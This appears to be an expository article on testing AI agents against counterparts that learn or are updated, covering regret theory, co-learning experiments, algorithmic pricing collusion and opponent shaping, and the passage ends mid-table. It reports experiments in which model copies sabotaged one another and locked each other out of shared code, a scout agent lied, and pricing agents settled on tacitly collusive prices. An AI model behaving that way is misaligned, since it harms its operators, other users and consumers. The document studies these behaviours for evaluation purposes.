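# Evaluating AI agents whose counterparts keep learning or being updated

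## Why a test result depends on the other agents

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by acting, observing what happens and acting again. Many current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write prose and code, use software tools and exchange messages. Evaluation means testing how well an agent does its job. If the job is solving equations, the equations don't change, so a good result this month is a fair guide to next month. But agents also bargain, set prices, play games and edit code that other agents are editing too. In these tasks, an agent's score depends partly on its counterparts, meaning any other agents, opponents or partners, whose behaviour affects it. Counterparts can learn, adapt to the agent under test, or be running on a new model by the time anyone relies on the result.

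*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides a language-model agent into three components: the model, a "harness" that runs the loop of planning, acting and observing, and a "scaffold" of tools, memory and outside services. A change to any of these can change what the agent does, so for testing purposes the same model with new instructions or a new memory tool is a different agent.

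### Policies, payoffs and scores

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. The rule may involve chance, as when a poker player bluffs one time in five. A payoff is a number that measures how well an interaction went for the agent, such as profit, games won, or the fraction of a task completed. Because chance affects payoffs, testers use the expected payoff, which is the average over many repetitions.

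The usual mathematical model is the Markov game, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sets out in standard form. In each state, all the agents act at once, and their joint action determines each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. An agent's return, J(π, c), is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Here π is the agent's own policy and c stands for the policies of its counterparts. Because the return depends on both, it is undefined for a policy until the counterparts' policies are specified.

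Testers usually want one number anyway, so they average. If D(c) is the weight on counterpart c, and the weights add up to 1, the agent's score is

S(π, D) = Σ D(c) × J(π, c), summed over all counterparts c.

Any score of this sort is measured against particular opponents, whether or not the tester recorded which ones. For a leaderboard with a single win rate per agent, D is whichever opponents the organisers happened to run, in the proportions they ran them. A reference population is a D that the tester has stated openly.

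The weights given to different "line-ups" of agents can greatly affect a test result. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014) defines its measures over weighted line-ups and gives the example of a small predator-and-prey game on a grid. In one line-up, the predators head for the bottom-right cell while the prey is elsewhere, and a given predator earns an average reward of −1. If a randomly moving agent replaces one of its teammates, the other predators notice the odd movement and go to the prey's cell. The given predator then earns almost +1 without any change to its policy.

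Suppose a buyer's agent negotiates with sellers' agents, and payoffs run from 0 to 1. It earns 0.9 against version A of the seller's agent and 0.4 against version B. At the time of the test, 10% of sellers run version B and the rest run version A, so the score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. Some months later, 60% of sellers run version B, and the same buyer's agent scores 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60. Testing it in ten thousand more negotiations with the original mix of sellers would only have measured the 0.85 more precisely.

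Rankings can flip too. Take a rival buyer's agent that earns 0.7 against either version. It loses the original comparison, 0.70 to 0.85, and wins the later one, 0.70 to 0.60. The crossover comes when version B reaches 40% of sellers. (A tester who kept the two payoffs, 0.9 and 0.4, could work all this out without running anything new. One who published only the average could not. And if a version C turns up, neither has a number for it.)

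### How counterparts change

Researchers call this condition non-stationarity, meaning that the environment an agent faces changes over time, here because its counterparts change. In the notation above, as Lin and colleagues point out, J can change even while the rules of the game and π stay fixed, because c has changed. A tester needs to know how c changed, since it can do so in different ways.

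A counterpart can adapt within an interaction without changing its policy. For example, a seller's agent might start out generous and harden after a lowball offer, using its memory or its context (the text a language model is given as input). "Be generous until someone lowballs, then stop" is one fixed rule, but the agent's behaviour under it varies with what the agent has observed. So even a snapshot, a stored model whose state never changes, can adapt in this sense. A test against the snapshot will capture the adaptation if it lasts as long as real interactions do. A five-message test of a fifty-message negotiation may well end before the seller hardens.

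Counterparts can also learn between interactions, and then their policies do change. An update rule is the procedure by which an agent's policy changes after experience, such as a round of training on past games or an operator's habit of editing the agent's instructions after poor results. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give rock-paper-scissors as the simplest example. Each player learns to beat whatever the other has played most. If player 1 favours paper, player 2 drifts towards scissors, player 1 then shifts towards rock, and the cycle may never end. This is co-adaptation, and a score taken at any one point during it is soon out of date.

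A counterpart can also change because its provider releases a new model or alters the old one (outside observers have recorded such changes in hosted models), or because its operator moves to another supplier. New entrants shift the weights in D even if no existing agent changes. Reid and colleagues imagine a reservation-booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, it competes with dozens of them for scarce slots, it is expected to respond faster, and the other agents have adapted their strategies. The example combines all of these changes, as real markets probably will.

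Some changes in a counterpart are reactions to the agent under test, and some would have happened anyway. Adaptation within an interaction is a reaction almost by definition. Replacement mostly isn't, because a provider with millions of customers does not time a release around one buyer's agent. An operator might, however, switch models because its current one keeps losing to that buyer. How far learning between interactions is a reaction depends on whose behaviour the counterpart learns from. In two-player rock-paper-scissors, all of the counterpart's experience comes from the other player. A seller's agent that retrains on last month's deals with a thousand different buyers learns very little from any one of them. But if all thousand buyers use the same agent, the seller's agent learns only from deals with that agent.

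When the other agents would have changed anyway, a tester can compare two candidate agents under the same forecast of D. This doesn't work when the other agents react to the candidate, because D then depends on π. Suppose the agent that earns 0.9 against version A and 0.4 against version B bargains so hard that 60% of sellers switch to version B to defend themselves, while a gentler agent earns 0.8 against version A and gives sellers no reason to switch. A test against version A favours the hard bargainer, but after deployment it earns 0.60 and the gentler agent still earns 0.80. Reid and colleagues use the machine learning term "performative" for this situation, in which deploying an agent helps produce the conditions that any later test would measure. Such reactions also complicate regret, the amount by which an agent earned less than it would have under a specified alternative, since the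 alternative might have provoked different reactions.

### What single-agent tests leave out

In a single-agent test, the c in J(π, c) stays constant or has no role. A set of programming exercises does not get harder because the agent has become good at them, or because another company has released a new model. Even an excellent test of this kind can contain no information about what happens when c changes. Reid and colleagues add that failures between agents often need many rounds to emerge and spread, and a question-and-answer test ends long before that.

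Developers still mostly test this way. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson found only two examples of multi-agent evaluation in system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model. One was a set of basic capability tests in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5 model, and the other was Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest.

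AI agents have begun to interact with one another. The share of GitHub projects that show coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic's economic research, and some large retailers have systems that reprice goods many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. But the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 seldom connected agents on purpose. Their agents typically met by accident, through a calendar, document or codebase that two people's agents both used. Even accidental meetings can cause trouble. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated four settings in which several users' agents share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone, and the problem behaviours varied considerably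 between models.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) gives the most direct illustration of a score changing with the counterparts. A "listener" agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, relying entirely on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a rate that was fixed within each run but varied between runs. As the lies became more frequent, the routing accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while the newer Mythos 5 held near 0.85. For each model, only the liar's behaviour changed between runs, so that change caused the drop in accuracy, though the size of the drop depended on the model. A liar that learned which lies worked, instead of following a script, might have done more damage.

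In another experiment, Anthropic had three copies of one model work on the same piece of software. Each was told to rewrite it in a different programming language, and none was told about the others. The agents sabotaged one another. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. Model version therefore affects the outcome, but all three agents always ran the same version. The experiment doesn't show what would happen to an unchanged Opus 4.6 agent if the other two were upgraded to Mythos 5, which is the situation operators will face.

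When the real counterparts belong to other companies and can't be brought into the laboratory, Reid and colleagues suggest simulating a range of plausible counterparts, possibly including further instances of the organisation's own agent. They accept that the results will be less valid than those of joint testing. Anthropic's findings suggest one reason for caution about using copies, which is that they may behave more alike than real counterparts would. In an early trial of a game-building project, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment on the same model gave their branch of the code an identical name. In a pricing game, between three and eight identical sellers matched one another's prices to the penny even after the researchers had removed every direct channel between them. A seller's profit in that game depends on its rivals' cooperation, so a market with one determined price-cutter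 presents different conditions. Anthropic itself expects agents outside its experiments to vary more than its own did, since they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models.

### Testing a policy, or a policy together with its update rule

So far we have treated the agent under test as fixed while everything around it changed. But many deployed agents change too, because they keep notes from one job to the next or their developers retrain them on recent interactions. We can test such an agent's current policy, frozen for the duration of the test, or we can test the policy together with its update rule. In the second case, the natural score is the average of J(π₁, c₁), J(π₂, c₂) and so on over a whole run of interactions, in which the agent's policy may differ each time.

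The two tests can give very different results. For example, a learner might play rock-paper-scissors, scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, by choosing whatever beats its opponent's most frequent move so far. Against an opponent who always plays paper, it soon settles on scissors and wins every round. If it is then frozen and faces an opponent who always plays rock, it loses every round. A learner that keeps updating does recover, but after a hundred rounds of paper it must lose about a hundred rounds to rock before rock overtakes paper in its records. A learner's score therefore depends on what it experienced before the test and on how long the test lasts.

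A learning agent's result also depends on its opponent. An opponent who knows this learner's rule can predict its next move and beat it nearly every time. A player who learns nothing and picks each move at random, with equal chances, breaks even on average against any opponent, including this one.

For language-model agents, the line between the policy and the update rule depends partly on the test setup. When an agent writes notes to a file, the result describes its policy if the tester wipes the file between runs. If the notes persist, the result describes the policy and the update rule together, and the order of the runs starts to matter. A developer who wipes the file during testing but ships the agent with its memory switched on has tested a different system from the one users will get.

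## What mathematics says about scoring an agent against learners

Reinforcement learning is trial-and-error learning from rewards. Proofs about single-agent reinforcement learning treat the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with one player and rules that never change. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each state. In a Markov decision process, these estimates converge to the correct values if the algorithm keeps trying every action in every state and has suitable settings.

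The proofs still hold when the environment includes a counterpart that follows a fixed policy, even one that involves chance, because the counterpart's random choices are just one more source of randomness. But if the counterpart learns, the same action in the same state may bring a high reward in January and a low one in March, and an estimate built from January's rewards is then out of date. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes this in terms of the best response, meaning the policy that gets the highest reward against given counterparts. The best π in J(π, c) depends on c, so the policy an agent is trying to learn can change as its counterpart learns.

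### Five ways to handle a changing counterpart

The survey sorts dozens of learning algorithms by how they cope with counterparts that change, from the simplest to the most elaborate. Its running example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time in each round whether to cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

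The simplest approach is to assume that the counterpart's policy is fixed. An algorithm called fictitious play does this by counting the counterpart's past moves and playing the best response to those frequencies. This works against a counterpart that defects at random three times in four, but it stops working if the counterpart switches to tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

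Other algorithms keep overwriting old experience with new, on the assumption that the recent past is a fair guide to the next round. One of them, WoLF-PHC, is designed to settle on a stable policy when both players use it, but it isn't guaranteed to do so if the other player uses a different algorithm.

A designer who knows roughly whom the agent will meet can have it respond to target opponents by preparing it for a particular list or class of strategies. The agent then does badly against a strategy that the designer left out. Alternatively, the agent can learn opponent models from scratch and replace a model when the opponent changes. This assumes that the opponent keeps each strategy for a long time and isn't reasoning about the agent in turn. Theory-of-mind algorithms drop the second assumption. The agent plays the best response to an opponent who is working out a best response to the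 agent, and so on for as many levels as the designer has the computing power to handle. The designer still has to supply the simple strategies at the lowest level.

Each assumption suggests a counterpart to test against, such as one that uses an unlisted strategy if the agent works from a list, or one that switches strategy suddenly if the agent forgets slowly.

### How far a score can move

Suppose a tester has scored an agent against one version of a counterpart, c, and the counterpart then changes to c′. Let f(x) be the agent's payoff, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, for an interaction x, where x includes every move. Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of that interaction with c and with c′. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between any event's probability under P and its probability under Q. It equals the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over the interactions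 that are more likely under P than under Q.

The change in the score is

J(π, c) − J(π, c′) = Σ f(x) × [P(x) − Q(x)].

Dropping the negative terms and replacing f(x) with 1, its highest possible value, gives an upper limit equal to the total variation distance. Swapping P and Q gives the same limit in the other direction, so the score can't rise or fall by more than this distance.

Testers can rarely measure the distance between whole interactions, but they can bound it using the differences at single steps. Suppose that after any history, the two versions' action distributions differ by at most ε. Testers can then simulate the versions side by side, with shared random numbers, so that they pick the same action with probability at least 1 − ε. As long as the versions have agreed so far, the agent under test has the same history in both simulations, so the same bound applies at the next step.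 The chance that they agree for all n steps is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the agent's score differs between the two versions by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the two versions differ by 1% at each of 50 steps, the limit is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.39. At 200 steps it is 0.87, and at 500 steps it is 0.99, which rules out almost nothing. To keep the limit at 0.39 over 500 steps, the two versions could differ by only about 0.1% at each step.

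A small change in a counterpart's behavior can greatly change an agent's score. For example, suppose two coding agents share a project that fails if the counterpart ever deletes a certain file. The counterpart's old version never deletes it, but the new version has a 1% chance of doing so at each of 50 steps. The success rate of the agent under test then drops from 100% to about 60%. If the score were instead an average over 50 separate steps, and each of the counterpart's moves affected only its own step, the same 1% could change the score by at most 0.01. The danger in long interactions therefore comes from moves that can't be undone or that alter everything after them. Comparing the two versions on single replies tends to miss this danger, but running whole interactions usually reveals it, since six runs of 50 steps have a 95% chance of including at least one deletion.

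Slow learning by the counterpart only delays the problem. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call adaptation "slow" if the counterpart's policy changes by less than a small amount between rounds, but ten changes of 0.1% can add up to 1%. One of their suggested measures averages the change over all states, so a counterpart could behave quite differently in one rare state and still count as slow. The limit derived above holds only if ε bounds the change after every history.

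### Two kinds of regret

Regret depends on the alternative, and against a learner there are two ways to work out what the alternative would have earned. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, set out the difference. Write a₁, a₂ and so on for the agent's actions, and uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for its payoff in round t, which can depend on all its earlier actions because the counterpart reacts to them. Then

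external regret = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

policy regret = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

External regret measures how much better some fixed action would have done against the moves the counterpart actually made. Policy regret measures how much better that action would have done if the agent had played it from the start and the counterpart had reacted to it. A "no-regret" algorithm is one whose regret, usually the external kind, grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round approaches zero.

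In 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, an agent that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Tit-for-tat cooperates once and defects 99 times, and no fixed action does better than defecting against that sequence. An agent that always cooperates gets 300. Tit-for-tat cooperates in every round in response, and always defecting against that same fixed sequence would have earned 500.

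| | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Total earned | 104 | 300 |
| Best fixed action against the same moves | 104 | 500 |
| External regret | 0 | 200 |
| Best fixed action if tit-for-tat reacts | 300 | 300 |
| Policy regret | 196 | 0 |

The agent with perfect external regret earns about a third as much as the other. (Neither total is the best possible. Cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last earns 302, but that isn't a fixed action, so neither regret takes it into account.)

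Testers who work from logs can make the same mistake without mentioning regret. If they replay the moves tit-for-tat made against the defector, a cooperating candidate earns 3 points in total, whereas it would earn 300 against the live strategy.

Low external regret can be a bad sign. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an algorithm that finds an action after which the counterpart always makes every option equally bad in the next round. By repeating this action, the agent keeps its regret near zero, because no alternative would have scored higher, but it learns nothing about how to do well.

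No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every counterpart. The proof uses a counterpart that permanently punishes one opening move, which the agent makes with some probability p. After that move, the agent's reward is 0 in every later round, whereas after any other opening it would be 1. Over T rounds the agent loses about p × T on average and cannot recover the loss by learning, even though its external regret is zero.

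The outlook is better if the counterpart remembers only the last m rounds, because the agent can then hold each action for a block of more than m rounds. The first rounds of a block reflect the counterpart's reaction to earlier actions, but the rest show how it responds to the current one. Learning this way is slower, and an algorithm with external regret of order √T ends up with policy regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the average shortfall per round is 0.01 instead of 0.001.

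*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) constructs an opponent against which a player cannot keep both regrets low. A player who repeats the same action scores ½ each round, one who breaks a run scores 1 in that round, and one whose previous two actions differed scores 0. Sticking to one action is the best policy, yet in every round a different action would have scored twice as much. The conflict disappears when both players use no-regret algorithms that are also stable, meaning that changing a few recent observations barely changes what they do. Tit-for-tat is not stable, because its next move depends entirely on one observation.

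Researchers have since extended policy regret to Markov games. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024), the counterpart chooses each policy in the light of the agent's policies so far. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, proved that an agent can achieve policy regret of order √T even when it sees only part of the state, and that no algorithm can improve on this order. The proof requires the counterpart to follow one fixed rule for reacting to the agent's recent policies, with a memory that is limited or fades quickly. Its responses must also vary smoothly, so that a small change in the agent's policy causes only a small change in the reaction. (Opponent-shaping algorithms go further and try to influence what the counterpart learns.)

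### Powers and Shoham's criteria

Earlier standards for learning agents had troubled Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004). One of them required a learner to settle on a stationary policy, which draws its action from the same distribution every round regardless of history. They objected that this concerns how an agent plays and not what it earns. Another, "universal consistency", amounts to having no external regret, and they pointed out that it would force an agent to defect against tit-for-tat forever. They proposed three requirements on the agent's average payoff instead:

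- Targeted optimality: against any opponent from a class that the designer specifies, the agent earns nearly as much as the best response would.
- Compatibility: against a copy of itself, it earns nearly as much as in the worst acceptable Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing alone, and it is acceptable here if no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for everyone.
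- Safety: against anyone at all, it earns nearly as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the opponent did.

"Nearly" means within a margin ε, with high probability, after a number of rounds that doesn't grow too fast as ε shrinks. The target class serves much the same purpose as a reference population, because the designer has to state which opponents the agent should do well against.

Powers and Shoham's algorithm meets all three requirements when the target class is stationary opponents, though halving ε takes eight times as many rounds. They also ran a tournament over a large collection of games, each played for 200,000 rounds, and the algorithm earned more than its rivals against every opponent except itself. But tit-for-tat isn't stationary, so the algorithm has only its safety guarantee against it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that guarantee is 1 per round, about what always defecting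 earns.

### Learners that never settle

Two learners playing each other may never settle, so an evaluator can't count on waiting until they do to test them. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studied a broad family of no-regret learners that give more probability to whatever would have earned more so far. In this game, the matcher shifts toward the side the opponent has been favoring while the opponent shifts away from the side the matcher has been favoring, so their strategies cycle.

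A proof in continuous time shows that, from almost any starting point, the two policies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. Their averages over time still settle at one half, and regret shrinks quickly throughout. A tester therefore can't tell from the average or the regret whether the learners are cycling.

This matters as soon as someone freezes one of them. Say the matcher's probability of showing heads swings between 20% and 80%. A snapshot from the top of the swing loses four times in five to an opponent who always shows tails. No fixed opponent could do that to a player who showed heads half the time, but that player is an average over many snapshots. (A score computed at an equilibrium has the same weakness if the real agents are still cycling.)

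Even average play may not converge when a game's payoffs vary on a regular schedule, as demand might over a day. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen even when the equilibrium stays the same throughout.

### When the game changes too

*A Black-box Approach for Non-stationary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2023) allows the game itself to change in any way. The total change, Δ, is the sum of the changes in rewards and transition probabilities from each episode to the next. The paper also defines regret differently, as the most that any player could gain by deviating alone in each episode, summed over all T episodes. If the players know Δ in advance, they can learn an equilibrium, play it, and start again from scratch on a suitable schedule. Their regret is then of order Δ^(1/4)T^(3/4), or (Δ/T)^(1/4)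 per episode. With a total change of 1 over 10,000 episodes, that is about 0.1 per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the game keeps changing at a steady rate, Δ grows in proportion to T, so the average does not shrink.

Players who don't know Δ have to keep checking whether their equilibrium still holds, and the order rises to Δ^(1/5)T^(4/5), or about 0.16 per episode in the same example. Checking leads to larger losses in a game than for a single agent. Detecting a difference of size D takes roughly 1/D² trials. A single agent loses about D on each trial, so for D = 0.1 it loses about 10 over the whole test. In a game, a trial may put the players in a position where someone could gain a great deal by deviating, so the loss from the same test can reach about 100.

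All of this assumes that every player runs the same algorithm, as when all the drivers in a city use one navigation app. Jiang and colleagues left open what a single agent could guarantee itself when the other players may run different algorithms.

*Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (Crippa, Gur and Light, 2025) does start from the individual agent. In its example, two sellers can each charge 1 or 2. Customers care little about price in the first half of the season and a lot in the second, so 2 is the better price at first and 1 is better later, whatever the rival does. In the second half, a seller whose rival charges 1 earns about 0.48 per potential customer by matching it and 0.27 by staying at 2. In the paper's simulation, two sellers using Exp3, a classic no-regret algorithm, learned the high price but failed to converge to the low one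 after the change. Ordinary no-regret learning only has to match the best single action over the whole season, so it can keep choosing an action with a good record after another becomes better. The rock-paper-scissors learner took a hundred losses to adjust after a hundred rounds of paper for the same reason.

The remedy is to compare the agent with a harder benchmark, the best sequence of actions with up to C switches. Crippa and colleagues call a policy "dynamic benchmark consistent" if its average regret against such sequences tends to zero. A version of Exp3 that meets this standard did follow the change in the simulations. They also proved that if the number of changes in the game grows more slowly than the number of rounds, suitable policies of this kind keep average play close to the current game's coarse correlated equilibria. These are patterns of joint play in which no player would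 gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others carried on as before. Restarting an ordinary no-regret algorithm at suitable intervals is enough to achieve this. If the benchmark allows fewer switches than the game has changes, an agent can be left permanently behind, even if everyone else does well.

However, these results still use external regret, which compares sequences of actions against the moves the counterparts actually made. It therefore helps with a market that drifts but not with a rival that retaliates.

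### One no-regret seller among colluding agents

A learner can also disrupt the results of the agents around it. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) considers N sellers who each set a price between 0 and 1 in every round. The cheapest seller gets all the customers and earns its price. Costs are zero, so the competitive price is close to 0. AI agents set the prices, and their strategies form an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game. In such an equilibrium, threats of retaliation can hold the price at 1. Then one seller replaces its agent with a human who uses a no-regret strategy.

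The rough argument starts from the fact that the sellers together earn at most 1 per round, so if they share it equally, each earns at most c = 1/N. At the equilibrium, no seller can earn noticeably more than c by changing strategy, even to a no-regret one. But a no-regret seller can earn so little only if its rivals' prices are usually low. If the lowest rival price is above p in a share s of the rounds, charging p every time would earn at least p × s, so s can be at most about c/p. Adding this up over all p gives an average market price of at most c × (1 + ln(1/c)), which is (1 + ln N)/N. That limit is 0.33 for 10 sellers and 0.06 for 100.

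Collina and colleagues prove a limit of the same order for any defector whose profit is no higher than the median, and they construct an equilibrium in which the price stays that high. With M defectors, the limit is M/e^(M−1), which is 0.74 for two, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

The result for a single defector depends on the other agents keeping their old strategies. If they can find out who has defected and settle on a new equilibrium, the price can stay close to 1 however many sellers there are. It can also stay there if the defector is the seller with the highest profit. A test with frozen pricing agents and one human could therefore show collusion collapsing in a market where it would return after the next round of updates. The result for several defectors holds whatever strategies the other agents use.

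In small markets, this bound hardly limits the price. With two sellers, (1 + ln N)/N is 0.85. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a first seller with an even stronger guarantee, under which it could not have gained by replacing every use of one price with another. The next seller to enter still has a strong incentive to use an algorithm that pushes prices above the competitive level, and both sellers profit. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that even when every seller minimises external regret, this does not by itself rule out arbitrarily high prices, although regret-minimising sellers reliably reached the competitive price in its simulations.

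### Where language models may not fit

Deployed language-model agents may break several of the assumptions behind these theorems. Arora's result assumes a counterpart with one fixed rule for reacting, but that rule changes when a provider replaces the model. An agent that keeps notes on past dealings can keep retaliating for one of them as long as the file exists, which is the unlimited-memory case where no guarantee is possible. The assumption of smooth responses is also doubtful, because a seller's agent instructed to end talks below a certain price will react very differently to two offers a cent apart on either side of that price.

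Nothing ensures that a frozen language model or a human seller has low regret. An operator who wants to rely on Collina and colleagues' limits would have to use records of prices and profits to check whether the seller's regret is low.

Most of the guarantees also concern long runs. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, a counterpart changes version once a month, and each change adds 1 to Δ. By Jiang and colleagues' formula, an agent with 30,000 interactions a month would have an average gap of order 0.08, which might be tolerable. For an agent that negotiates ten contracts a month, the gap would be of order 0.56, which guarantees very little.

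The limit based on total variation distance needs no assumption about how or why the counterpart changed, but it is hard to use on text. Two versions of a model rarely write exactly the same sentence, so the distance between their replies is close to 1 even if they always make the same offers. A tester can get a useful figure by grouping replies that mean the same thing, such as all the ways of accepting a price of 40, but the limit then holds only if the agent under test also treats those replies alike.

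## Experiments in which both sides learn

Regret bounds limit how badly a learner can do, but they seldom predict how two particular learners will end up behaving. A co-learning experiment tests this directly by having the agents play each other while both keep learning. The experimenter records the payoffs throughout the run and then examines the agents' final policies.

### Two pricing algorithms

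The best-known example comes from economics. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products and set their prices at the same moment, period after period. If firm i charges pᵢ, its sales are

qᵢ = exp((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) / [exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + exp((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

Here aᵢ is the quality of the firm's product, a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and a smaller μ makes customers more willing to switch for a lower price. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms played for a single period, the Nash equilibrium price would be about 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The firms choose among 15 prices, from just below the Nash price to just above the monopoly price.

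Each firm runs Q-learning. Its table has a row for every pair of prices that the two firms might have charged last period (225 of them) and a column for every price it could charge next. The 3,375 entries are estimates of long-run profit. Suppose the firm is in state s, charges price a, earns profit r and finds itself in state s′. It then changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + δ × maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

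The new evidence, in brackets, is the profit just earned plus the table's highest estimate of long-run profit from the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards that evidence, and δ, here 0.95, is the weight on future profit.

In period t, the firm picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt) and otherwise charges the price with the highest entry in the current row. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, β is 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the chance of a random price is still 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million. The rival's behaviour also keeps changing throughout, so the usual convergence proof doesn't apply.

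To measure how far the firms get from competition, the researchers put profits on a scale, the Collusion Index (their own name for it is the "average profit gain"):

Collusion Index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (joint monopoly profit − competitive profit)

With these settings, each firm earns about 0.223 per period at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. A profit of 0.320 therefore gives an index of about 85%.

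Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of α and β on a large grid. They treated a session as finished once neither firm's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions finished, after about 400,000 periods when the firms explored little and several million when they explored a lot. The average in the middle of the grid was 850,000. The index was between 70% and 90% across the grid, although the firms never communicated and nobody had programmed them to collude.

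High prices alone don't prove collusion, because two poor learners might not have learned that undercutting is profitable. The researchers checked this by making retaliation impossible or ineffective. Firms with no memory of past prices, which could not punish undercutting, had an index only slightly above what the coarse set of prices produces by itself. When δ was 0.35, so that future losses mattered little, the index was 16%.

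After a session had converged, they also made one firm cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most against its rival's current price, and then let both firms follow their learned policies. The rival cut its price in response, and both prices climbed back over the following periods, usually within five to seven. In more than 95% of cases, the retaliation made the original cut unprofitable. After a small forced cut, both firms went even lower in the next period, which would not happen if prices were merely drifting back to their resting point. This response is part of the learned policies, but an observer who watched only the steady high prices would not have seen it, because it appears only after a disturbance.

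The index fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Calvano and colleagues found that, of all the variations they tried, collusion weakened most when one firm entered and left the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. In that case the index dropped below 60%, and the firms' policies were best responses to each other in fewer than 10% of sessions, compared with about half in the main experiment.

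### Steering a counterpart that learns

Neither pricing algorithm accounts for how its own prices affect what the other learns. In opponent shaping, an agent does account for its influence on the other's learning. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, an early method that formalizes this idea.

Let θ stand for the parameters that determine the agent's policy and φ for those of its counterpart, with returns J₁ and J₂. A naive learner changes θ in whichever direction raises its own return fastest, as if φ were going to stay the same:

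θ ← θ + α ∇θ J₁

A LOLA agent assumes that its counterpart is about to take a naive step of its own, Δφ = η ∇φ J₂, and tries to raise the return it will get after that step, J₁(θ, φ + Δφ). For small steps, this is approximately J₁ + (Δφ)ᵀ ∇φ J₁. Since Δφ depends on θ, differentiating it adds a term to the update:

θ ← θ + α ∇θ J₁ + αη (∇φ J₁)ᵀ ∇θ∇φ J₂

The factor ∇φ J₁ measures how much the agent would gain from a change in its counterpart's policy. The factor ∇θ∇φ J₂ measures how the agent's own policy alters the direction in which the counterpart learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agent gains if its counterpart cooperates more, and the counterpart has more reason to cooperate if the agent cooperates in return. The extra term therefore pushes the agent towards reciprocity even where the naive gradient points towards defection.

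Foerster and colleagues used a game in which each player received −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the other player received −3. Each policy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the −2 they would have received by always defecting. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the naive pairs.

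Another set of runs included mixed pairs, with these payoffs per round:

| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner earns | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA agent earns | −1.28 | −1.04 |

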